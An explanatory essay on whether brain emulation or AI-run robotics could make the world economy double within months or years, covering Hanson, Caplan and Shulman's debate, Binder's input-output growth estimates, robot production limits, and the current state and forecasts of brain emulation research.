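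A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, concluded that growth this extreme did not require brain emulation. The reader argued that self-reproducing machines could convert the solar system into useful equipment in a few dozen doublings with very little supervision. Since that was "just a matter of automating existing tech", they thought it could happen much sooner than brain emulation. The reader is right that Hanson's case for rapid growth works without emulation. The claim about timing needs separate evidence, because nobody has yet built a machine that can mine its own materials and make a complete copy of itself.

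### Caplan's objection

In June 2016 Caplan, writing on Econlib, called the forecast that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim". He said he would be amazed if emulation even doubled the world's growth rate. He argued that zoning laws, other regulations, scarce natural resources and a shortage of good locations would all slow growth, and that if ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual speed.

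Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles delayed those eras, but people overcame them. They would have a strong reason to overcome obstacles again if doing so might let one city or nation dominate the world.

In his 2016 Econlib reply, Caplan argues that for the economy to double every month, it would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He accuses Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. Caplan can believe there is a 1% chance of brain emulations within a century, but he considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that they would lead to monthly doubling if they did arrive. A few days earlier, he had written on Econlib that the world economy would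 never double even in a year.

Hanson's reply shows that people can overcome bottlenecks, but not that they can do so at any speed. Farming societies took about 900 years to double their output, and industrial ones about 15. Neither case shows whether mines, power lines and planning permits could double every month. Caplan offers no calculation for his odds, and one in a million is a very confident estimate for an economy that nobody has observed. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that Caplan seems to accept that standard models predict much faster growth when factories can make substitutes for workers. The argument is then about whether those models leave out something important. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that many economists still think they do.

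Most of Caplan's bottlenecks would affect both brain emulation and AI. A planning board could delay a data centre whether it would house ems or AI systems. Caplan expects little practical difference between the two, because companies would choose to copy the most robot-like people.

### How abrupt and how contested?

In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson predicts an open and competitive market for emulations. He expects several projects to race to build them, with information leaking between the teams. The first team to sell emulations might need months or years to get regulatory approval and persuade customers to reorganise their work. Hanson expects the economy to then settle into a new, faster rate of growth.

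Carl Shulman, who writes about the effects of advanced AI, doubted that the leading project would sell its ems so readily. Once it could run an emulated engineer for less than the wage of a human one, it could put copies of its own engineers to work on making emulation cheaper. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, his reply to Hanson, he describes this with a simple equation:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

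Here *s* is the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Since *e* depends on *s*, past research affects how many researchers the project can run. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the stock of research doubles at a steady pace. If *e* rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. Steady growth would therefore be something of a coincidence. Ten times the hardware would make research go ten times as fast, and Shulman thought a government could supply enough for many millions of copies.

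Hanson replied that ems working for their own maker aren't free, because the maker gives up the rent other companies would have paid. He added that anyone else with money could fund research too. Shulman answered that other companies couldn't buy research as cheaply while only one project knew how to make inexpensive ems, and that selling ems would risk giving the secret away. Much therefore depends on how long a project could keep its secrets. Hanson thought it wouldn't be very long. Shulman thought a few months was quite common, and ems running at a thousand times human speed could do a great deal of research in that time.

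Shulman also expected governments to seize emulation technology from any private company, because it would upset the military balance and push human wages below subsistence. A state could copy people it trusted and use the copies to run its army and watch its population. But Hanson thought emulation was no more likely to start a fight for control than other technologies that let their owners undercut competitors on cost. *The Age of Em* generally assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so if Shulman is right, the growth rate would depend much more on what one government decided to build.

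Shulman also asked whether a million emulated researchers, working at a thousand times human speed, could design a superhuman AI system within a month. Hanson expected large gains in efficiency, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them mad would also know enough to improve their minds. In either case, emulation might start the growth era, but AI systems or heavily redesigned minds could soon be doing most of the work.

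## How fast could the economy grow with current production methods and no human workers?

Hanson's estimate that factories could copy themselves within weeks left out most of their suppliers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder includes them. Using US government data on what each industry buys, he replaces the workers with robots and computers and calculates how fast all industries together could reproduce themselves if they reinvested everything they made. Economists call this the maximum growth rate, or the von Neumann rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

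### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy has only a steelworks and a machine shop. The same kind of machine works in both, and nobody has to operate it. The numbers are invented:

- Each machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year.
- Each machine in the machine shop makes one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines in each industry, the steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the shop to build 100 machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines, and the other 80 add to the stock of 200. The economy therefore grows at 0.40 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.40 = 1.7 years. If the owners keep dividing new machines equally between the two industries, growth continues at the same rate.

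Dividing the machines equally between the steelworks and the shop gives the fastest growth that can be sustained. If more than half are in the steelworks, some of the steel has no use, and if more than half are in the shop, some machines stand idle because there is too little steel.

Replacing workers with robots would slow growth, because the robots must also be built. If every machine needed a robot operator that took a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine itself, the economy would have to reproduce the equivalent of 220 machines instead of 200. Growth would fall to 100/220 − 0.10 = 0.35 a year, but the economy would still double in about two years.

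### From two industries to 398

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of the metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

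The 2017 table, in the form Binder uses, covers 398 industries. It shows only what each industry uses up, so it includes the steel in a car but not the press that shaped it. Binder adds the presses, buildings and other capital from separate government accounts, which list about 60 types of asset. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and buildings 2–4%, so he calculates replacement separately for each type.

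The calculation then takes the same form as the example:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. Nothing is left for consumers or export. For machines in the example, the equation is 100 = 0 + 20 + 0.40 × 200. With 398 industries, a computer has to solve it, and the solution gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

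That mix is very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from under 1% to 7%. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. These shares are only rough because they use current prices, which would change a great deal.

With free labour and factories running their current hours, the maximum growth rate is 61% a year. This is more than twice the 28% that the *AK* model gave for an economy with capital worth three years of output, mainly because much of a country's capital is houses, shops and hospitals, which an economy devoted to copying its own factories wouldn't need to build.

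Longer hours would raise the rate further, because most factories stand idle for part of the week. The rate would be 0.85 if factories ran day and night with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, and 1.38 if they never stopped. Binder expects robot-run factories to fall between these two cases.

The result does not depend on peculiarities of American industry. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder gets an average of 0.54 a year after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France the highest of those he keeps, at 0.68. The coarser data also give 0.54 for the United States, so their lack of detail probably accounts for some of the gap from 0.61.

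### Robots, resources, delays and saving

Binder then adds the costs that the free-labour case leaves out. Each row of the table includes all the costs in the rows above it.

| Growth rate per year | Current hours | Emergency hours | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
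| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder assumes a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it can work around the clock. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips would replace about 130 workers and cost about $425,000, including its share of a data centre. At his wage figures, it would pay for itself in about 17 days, although he says about a week.

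The estimates of these costs matter little unless they are much too low. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times the computing power, growth at current hours would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 per year, and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder's table shows this drop of about two-fifths, although he writes in his August article that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

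**Mining and energy.** As companies use up the best ores, they need more equipment to produce each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. But iron would hardly get more expensive, and steel is the metal a growing industrial economy needs most. Poorer ores would therefore lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

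Oil is a more serious limit. People have used about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels. An economy doubling every year would reach that size in under two and a half years. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

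Binder doubles the capital that mining and fossil-fuel extraction need, to allow for poorer ores and a change of energy supply. This lowers growth at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.70. Replacing fossil fuels completely, at costs projected for 2030, lowers it further, to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. He concedes that four hours of storage would not be enough for a real grid. Construction delays would reduce these last two rates to roughly 0.44 and 0.40, which means the economy would double in 1.6 to 1.7 years. His headline figures therefore apply to an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel.

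**Construction delays.** A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything, and the faster the economy grows, the more output is lost by waiting. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since materials arrive throughout construction, the average wait is about half the building time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

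With these delays, and if people reinvested everything, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.59 a year at emergency hours, doubling in 1.2 years. With non-stop production, it could grow at 0.95 a year and double in nine months.

**Saving.** People would consume some of the output. Binder estimates how much with the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. Actual growth is then

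(*g* − *ρ*) / *η*

where *g* is the maximum rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results correspond to *ρ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1.5. Growth falls to 0.32 or 0.57 a year, and the doubling time rises to 2.2 or 1.2 years.

People in this model still invest far more than people do now, putting 54–60% of output into growth after replacing worn-out equipment. If they put only a fifth of net output into growth, the automated economy would double every 3.6 to 5.9 years. That would be much faster than today's growth, but below the 30%-a-year threshold for explosive growth.

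Binder argues that competition would keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect rival states to invest heavily, but it is less persuasive for a country whose citizens own the machines and can vote to spend the proceeds.

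Growth also depends on working hours. With all the costs and Ramsey saving, the economy grows by about 26% over a full year at current hours, just short of the explosive threshold, and by 38% at emergency hours. Both figures are for physical output, and GDP could grow more slowly.

### An economy without offices

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder calculates how much faster the economy would grow without the costs of having people at work. The largest saving comes from office and commercial buildings, both owned and rented, followed by the management and administrative services that coordinate staff. He also takes 10% off the cost of factory buildings and vehicles, as a rough allowance for things like toilets, car parks and drivers' cabs.

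These cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shorten the doubling time from about twelve months to nine and a half. Both rates assume emergency hours, construction at the fastest demonstrated speed, and no waiting for permits. They leave out the extra cost of mining and energy, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.59 above. Binder is more confident in these cuts than in his other adjustments.

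Binder then considers bigger changes to current methods. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, because the economy will have far outgrown it for almost all of its working life. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would support faster growth. Companies could also use more labour and less equipment, because a robot worker would cost only about 8% of a human wage.

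Older production methods might help for the same reason. American manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. When he lets a computer choose the cheapest method for each comparable product from tables going back to that year, and adds his other improvements, growth reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year.

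His central estimate from all these changes is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The evidence for the upper part of this range is weak. The limits on how cheaply companies could build each type of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The estimates of how far companies would switch from machinery to labour are based on small changes in wages, whereas this scenario involves a fall of more than 90%.

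### Why would the first doubling take longer?

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose instead that 180 of the 200 machines in the two-industry example are in the steelworks, which mostly supplies carmakers, and can't be moved. The 20 machines in the shop can make only 20 new ones in the first year, just enough to replace those that wear out.

The owners can correct the imbalance by sending every new machine to the shop. After 2.2 years each industry has about 145 machines, and growth at 0.40 a year can begin. The first doubling, to 400 machines in total, takes three years, and each later doubling takes 1.7 years.

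The US economy has a similar imbalance, with too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. Binder used the 2017 tables, combined into 71 industries, to look for the fastest path to the mix that supports maximum growth. His model, unlike the example, didn't let household consumption fall below today's level.

Machinery and basic metals double within months on this path, because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy takes much longer because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of capital. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses it as the best single measure of the size of the economy. The table assumes that factories run at emergency hours.

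| Share of output invested | Average construction delay | First doubling of energy | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% of output would not speed it up, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make machinery and power stations can expand. Converting or scrapping existing buildings would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and houses would contribute little to building foundries.

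The prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom than before it.

These are best-case paths under the conditions Binder sets. He uses a computer to choose every investment years ahead, with perfect knowledge of what each industry will need. Real investors would sometimes build too many robot factories and too few power lines. He also assumes that automation works well from the start, although companies would need time to learn how to use it. But firms might start building more machinery and power stations before AGI arrived, which would shorten the changeover.

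### Could manufacturers build enough robots?

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, offers a check on the early part of this path. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and examines how quickly factories and their suppliers could expand.

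The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of these a year. Current production could therefore supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer because other industries also buy reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands might each need three times as many reducers.

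Manufacturers could make more reducers, which need precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre but not the clean rooms or far finer precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, although converting a car plant could take less than a year.

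By one estimate, if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusually good luck.

Binder's 20 million is the total number of robots, not the number made per year. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and then doubled over the next year, factories would make another 7 to 14 million robots in that year. With those made earlier included, a total of 20 million after four years is near the top of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible. But they assume that people run the factories, and they leave out any help from the robots. That help would matter more in later years.

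Military production also shows how quickly a determined government can expand an industry. During the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold, according to figures collected by Denain and Rivière. These examples make rapid growth in robots more plausible, but they are weaker evidence about the whole economy, because the government converted car factories to make military vehicles. An economy cannot double all its output by taking factories from other industries.

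### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar also use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could double about once a year with current physical technology.

One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare what factories produce with the capital they use. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four. After allowing for other costs and longer working hours, they estimate that the capital could reproduce itself in a year or less.

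The other way to make the estimate starts from the price of a robot. A $100,000 humanoid that did the work of six people earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the manufacturer can use an existing factory. Doubling the number of robots also requires building new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour might then bring it back down to about a year. The need for new factories also explains how Binder's $30,000 robot can pay for itself in six weeks while the economy he describes takes about a year to double.

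The agreement with Binder adds less support than it seems to, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output and capital, and both analyses use data from the same US agency. Davidson and Hadshar's comparison also covers only manufacturing, while Binder includes the mines and power stations that supply it. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident in its methods than usual.

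Davidson and Hadshar also expect a large gain in physical output before robots replace manual workers. AI could watch these workers through cameras, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. They guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

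Tenfold is probably too high, because the workers would still have the same machines. Under the standard formula for output, doubling both the number of manual workers and their productivity would raise output about 2.5 times. The threefold gain for firms is also doubtful. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* attributes only about a third of the gap between average and top factories to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by perhaps 10–15%. On these figures, AI direction would increase physical output a little under threefold. That would still be an enormous change, and it could happen before the robots were ready.

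### Do the assumptions hold?

The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism of the maximum growth rate. That rate is what the machines could achieve if people organised the whole economy around copying them, which people might not want to do.

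**Fixed proportions.** Binder assumes that doubling an industry's output takes exactly twice as much of every input. This makes his estimate too low in some ways, because companies can replace scarce materials. An aluminium cable, for example, can carry the same current as a copper one at half the weight, though it has to be thicker. But the assumption also hides shortages of particular parts. Even with 398 industries, the tables combine reducers with many other products, so they would not show a shortage of reducers.

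Chips might be a larger problem. A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chips could hold back the whole expansion because the industry that makes them is very complex and takes years to enlarge. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed and that a larger industry could make up for long waits. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied this in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a broader industry.

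*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives a much lower growth rate. It estimates that AGI would raise growth in advanced chip production from 14% a year to 17–18%. The writer has spent more than three years introducing AI into chip factories, but calls the estimate a guess. If it is right, chip output would take more than four years to double, so it could not keep up with an economy that doubled every year.

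How soon a shortage of chips would limit growth would depend on how much computing power an AI worker needs. If Binder's figure is right, a million servers would replace about 130 million people, so chips might not limit growth for several years. But estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by up to a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed a hundred times as much as Binder assumes, the same servers would replace only 1.3 million people, and chips could be scarce from the start.

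Binder's maximum rate assumes no foreign trade, so the United States would make everything it needs by American methods. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has nobody to trade with, but the American figures may not represent industries based mainly in other countries. Binder's calculations for other rich countries help with this, but he could not find reliable data for China. He expects China's maximum rate to be somewhat higher because its industries use more labour and less capital.

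**Regulation.** Governments could refuse to let companies build. In his August article, Binder argues that companies would then build their factories in a neighboring country, and that any country that refused would soon be much poorer than its rivals. This makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but permits could still be slow. If they raised the average wait for buildings to two years, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 per year, before counting the extra resource costs. The economy would still double in under a year and a half.

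Binder assumes in his growth calculations that machines can do every industrial task, and he examines this assumption in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5*. He breaks down into tasks the occupations that an economy growing at its maximum rate would need. More than half of the work either becomes unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, 8% is inspecting or measuring things, and the remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity.

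Half of this manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can redesign the process to suit the robots. Even there, although machines can cut, strip and join electrical wires, none can assemble a complete wiring harness, because loose cables bend unpredictably. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and 18% is maintenance and repair. Repairs may be the hardest to automate, since breakdowns vary and a mechanic often has to reach into a cramped space.

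The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity, because they lack anything like the 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of a human hand. Binder agrees that robot hands are much worse than human ones, but he thinks most industrial work doesn't require human-level dexterity. People farm and weld with artificial limbs that end in a two-pronged hook, and a robot can have a welding torch fixed directly to its arm.

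These examples make a strong case for much of the factory work. They are less convincing for repairs, where the tool and the angle change from job to job. Binder also says he has not gone through construction work task by task to see which parts existing robot bodies could do.

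## What would it take to emulate a human brain, and when might it happen?

Binder's growth rates depend on having a machine mind that can do the work. Brain emulation would provide one by copying a human brain, which requires a scan of that brain's wiring and knowledge of the rules its neurons follow. Scanning is mostly a problem of scale and money, but working out the rules is a scientific problem, and nobody knows how much of it is left to solve.

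A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses, the junctions that pass signals between neurons, range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count Zanichelli and colleagues give is 164 trillion, but it covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so a round figure of 170 trillion for the whole brain may be too low.

### Scanning one brain's wiring

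No scanner can trace the wiring of a living brain, so a laboratory has to preserve a dead one with chemicals, cut it up and photograph it. The pixels are 10 to 20 nanometres across, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes.

Electron microscopy is the established way to take the pictures. It needs slices only tens of nanometres thick, and a human brain cut into 30-nanometre slices would make about three million. A newer alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells and pulls the cells' structures apart. Once the tissue is about 16 times as long in each direction, synapses are visible under a light microscope. A human brain enlarged this much would fill about five cubic metres.

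| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscopes to image a human brain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 2–5 mm³ | 240,000–600,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, at the speed of a test on mouse cortex | 1.3 mm³ | about 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics (hypothetical) | about 75 mm³ | about 16,000 |

These figures scale up results and estimates for mice, whose brains are about 2,400 times smaller than ours. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues think it would take 40 to 50 microscopes. In the expansion test, a microscope imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours.

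So expansion microscopy is not yet faster at tracing wiring. The case for it rests on the bottom row of the table. A microscope called ExA-SPIM collects image data 56 times as fast as the one in the test, though so far only at a resolution too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with the finer preparation, they would need 16,000 microscopes at roughly $175,000 to $250,000 each, or about $3–4 billion. The Wellcome Trust put the cost of imaging one mouse brain with electron microscopes at $200–300 million. Multiplying that by 2,400 for a human brain gives $480–720 billion. The $3–4 billion covers only the microscopes, so the comparison understates the full cost of expansion microscopy, but the gap is very wide.

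Expansion microscopy also lets technicians stain particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show little of this chemistry.

Correcting the software's mistakes has cost more than taking the pictures. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, software found about 16,000 cells. Experts needed over three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected neurons. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons estimates that this work costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, which would come to $86 trillion for a human brain.

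The amount of human work needed is falling quickly, however. By 2020, reconstructing 22,000 fly neurons had taken an estimated 50 to 100 person-years. A few years later, reconstructing about 140,000 took 33. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that assesses whether two fragments would make a plausible neuron if joined. According to Schons, it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. A human brain would still cost about $1 trillion, so the cost must fall much further, but Schons expects software to do nearly all of the proofreading within years.

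The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to make each neuron in a mouse produce its own combination from a set of 18 proteins, which acts as a colour code. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as tracing with a single colour. The method would be much harder to use on people, because the neurons have to be alive to make the proteins.

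### Working out how neurons behave

Wiring alone doesn't determine what neurons do. In one experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Engineers represent each neuron as a formula with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. Schons says that even a fairly simple version has 100 to 10,000 of these numbers, so a human brain would have between 9 trillion and 900 trillion. Researchers record real neurons and adjust the numbers until the formula matches the recordings. Many different settings can produce the same activity, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

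Nobody can collect such data for a whole mammalian brain. Reading every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion readings a second. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons twice a second, or about two million readings a second. Brain tissue also scatters light, which limits microscopes to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, surgeons have used fine electrodes during operations to record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

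This leaves researchers with a plan that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in detail. They would collect complete data on wiring, chemistry and activity in small animals, learn to predict the activity from the wiring and chemistry, and then apply the same method to scans of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative. Any forecast of human emulation depends on it, because researchers know of no other way to set most of the numbers.

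### Why is learning harder?

Neurons respond to a signal in milliseconds, and researchers have good equations for this response. Learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes and hours, and the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones over days and weeks.

These slower changes are hard to observe. A detailed scan destroys the tissue, so a laboratory can't image the same synapse before and after an animal learns something. Recordings of activity don't help much because they are too short, lasting at most about a hundredth of the animal's life in every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined.

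Learning also depends on chemistry inside the cell. Zebrafish larvae gradually stop fleeing from a repeated, harmless stimulus, but they can't remember this for long unless their cells make new proteins. Hormones and other signalling chemicals affect learning too. Researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the brain's slower chemical messengers, while the worm alone has genes for over 300 small signalling proteins.

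If an emulation got the fast rules right but left the synapses fixed, it might answer a question sensibly but would soon forget what the conversation was about. Its owners could restart it from the scan, but it would only ever know what the original person knew on the day of the scan. This might be tolerable for very short tasks, and most workers in Hanson's scenario are temporary copies. But somebody has to train the original, and skills would go out of date quickly in an economy that doubled every month or even every year. The only way to teach such an emulation a new trade would be to train a living person for years and scan another brain, so growth would again depend on living people, whom emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

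### What have researchers emulated so far?

In 2008, when whole brain emulation was still mostly theoretical, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it. The roadmap gave the field its distinction between an emulation and a simulation. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, nobody reviewed the field on this scale again for almost 20 years. In that time, the amount of data that researchers could record from neurons each second grew about a hundredfold, and they mapped the fly's complete wiring diagram, as they had already done for the worm.

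| Animal | Neurons | Wiring traced in full detail | What a model has reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | All | Responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Part of a cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain) | Responses of a patch of visual cortex to moving stripes |

The worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), connects 136 simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The worm's movements change what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. The team checked only five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled a real worm's. The model shows that a simulated brain and body can produce lifelike movement together, but the synapses could be wrong and still give the same result.

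The fly model is better evidence that wiring is informative. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report, and his colleagues built it from the traced connections of more than 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple formula and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of synapses, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The team then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were right.

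That is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number. But the model has no body and can't learn, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. The tests also focused on two circuits that biologists already knew well.

For the mouse, a 2020 model from the Allen Institute contains about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team estimated the connections from many experiments instead of tracing them in one brain, then tuned the model to match the recorded firing rates in each layer. The model also reproduced the neurons' preferences for stripes moving in particular directions. Researchers later found that its electrical currents across the layers didn't match recordings, and the connections needed further adjustment.

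Larval zebrafish may soon provide better data than any of these animals. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons, most of the brain, in one fish over two hours, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that the researchers expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. With it, they could test for the first time in a vertebrate how well the wiring of a nearly complete brain predicts its activity.

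A human-scale brain simulation already exists, but it isn't an emulation in any useful sense. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of the brain's speed. The group guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the work mainly showed that a supercomputer can handle that many simple neurons.

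In a 2026 essay, Schons lists four things that any serious emulation must include: the wiring, realistic activity, learning, and the influence of hormones and cells other than neurons. He says no existing model of any animal has all four.

### Forecasts for a human emulation

Schons gives the most specific forecast. He led the State of Brain Emulation Report and bases his dates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts.

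| Milestone | Date | Cost | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model of a fly or larval fish | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | about $100 million | Not given |
| First convincing mouse model | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| First human model | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Schons describes the mouse and human dates as optimistic, and they apply only if the fly or fish model succeeds. If the human model took the extra 20 to 50 years, it would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also assumes in his budget that equipment will get cheaper. He estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

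The late-2040s model would also fall short of an emulated worker. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. Hanson's economy depends on copying somebody who already knows how to do a job. The owners of a generic brain would have to teach it a job, which brings back the problem of learning. For the growth question, the late 2040s is therefore closer to the earliest plausible date than to a central estimate.

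Progress on mapping the mouse brain will be an early test of the forecast. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. By 2025, changes in the institutes' funding priorities seemed to have affected one of the programme's largest projects, though the technical work was continuing.

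### What could more money change?

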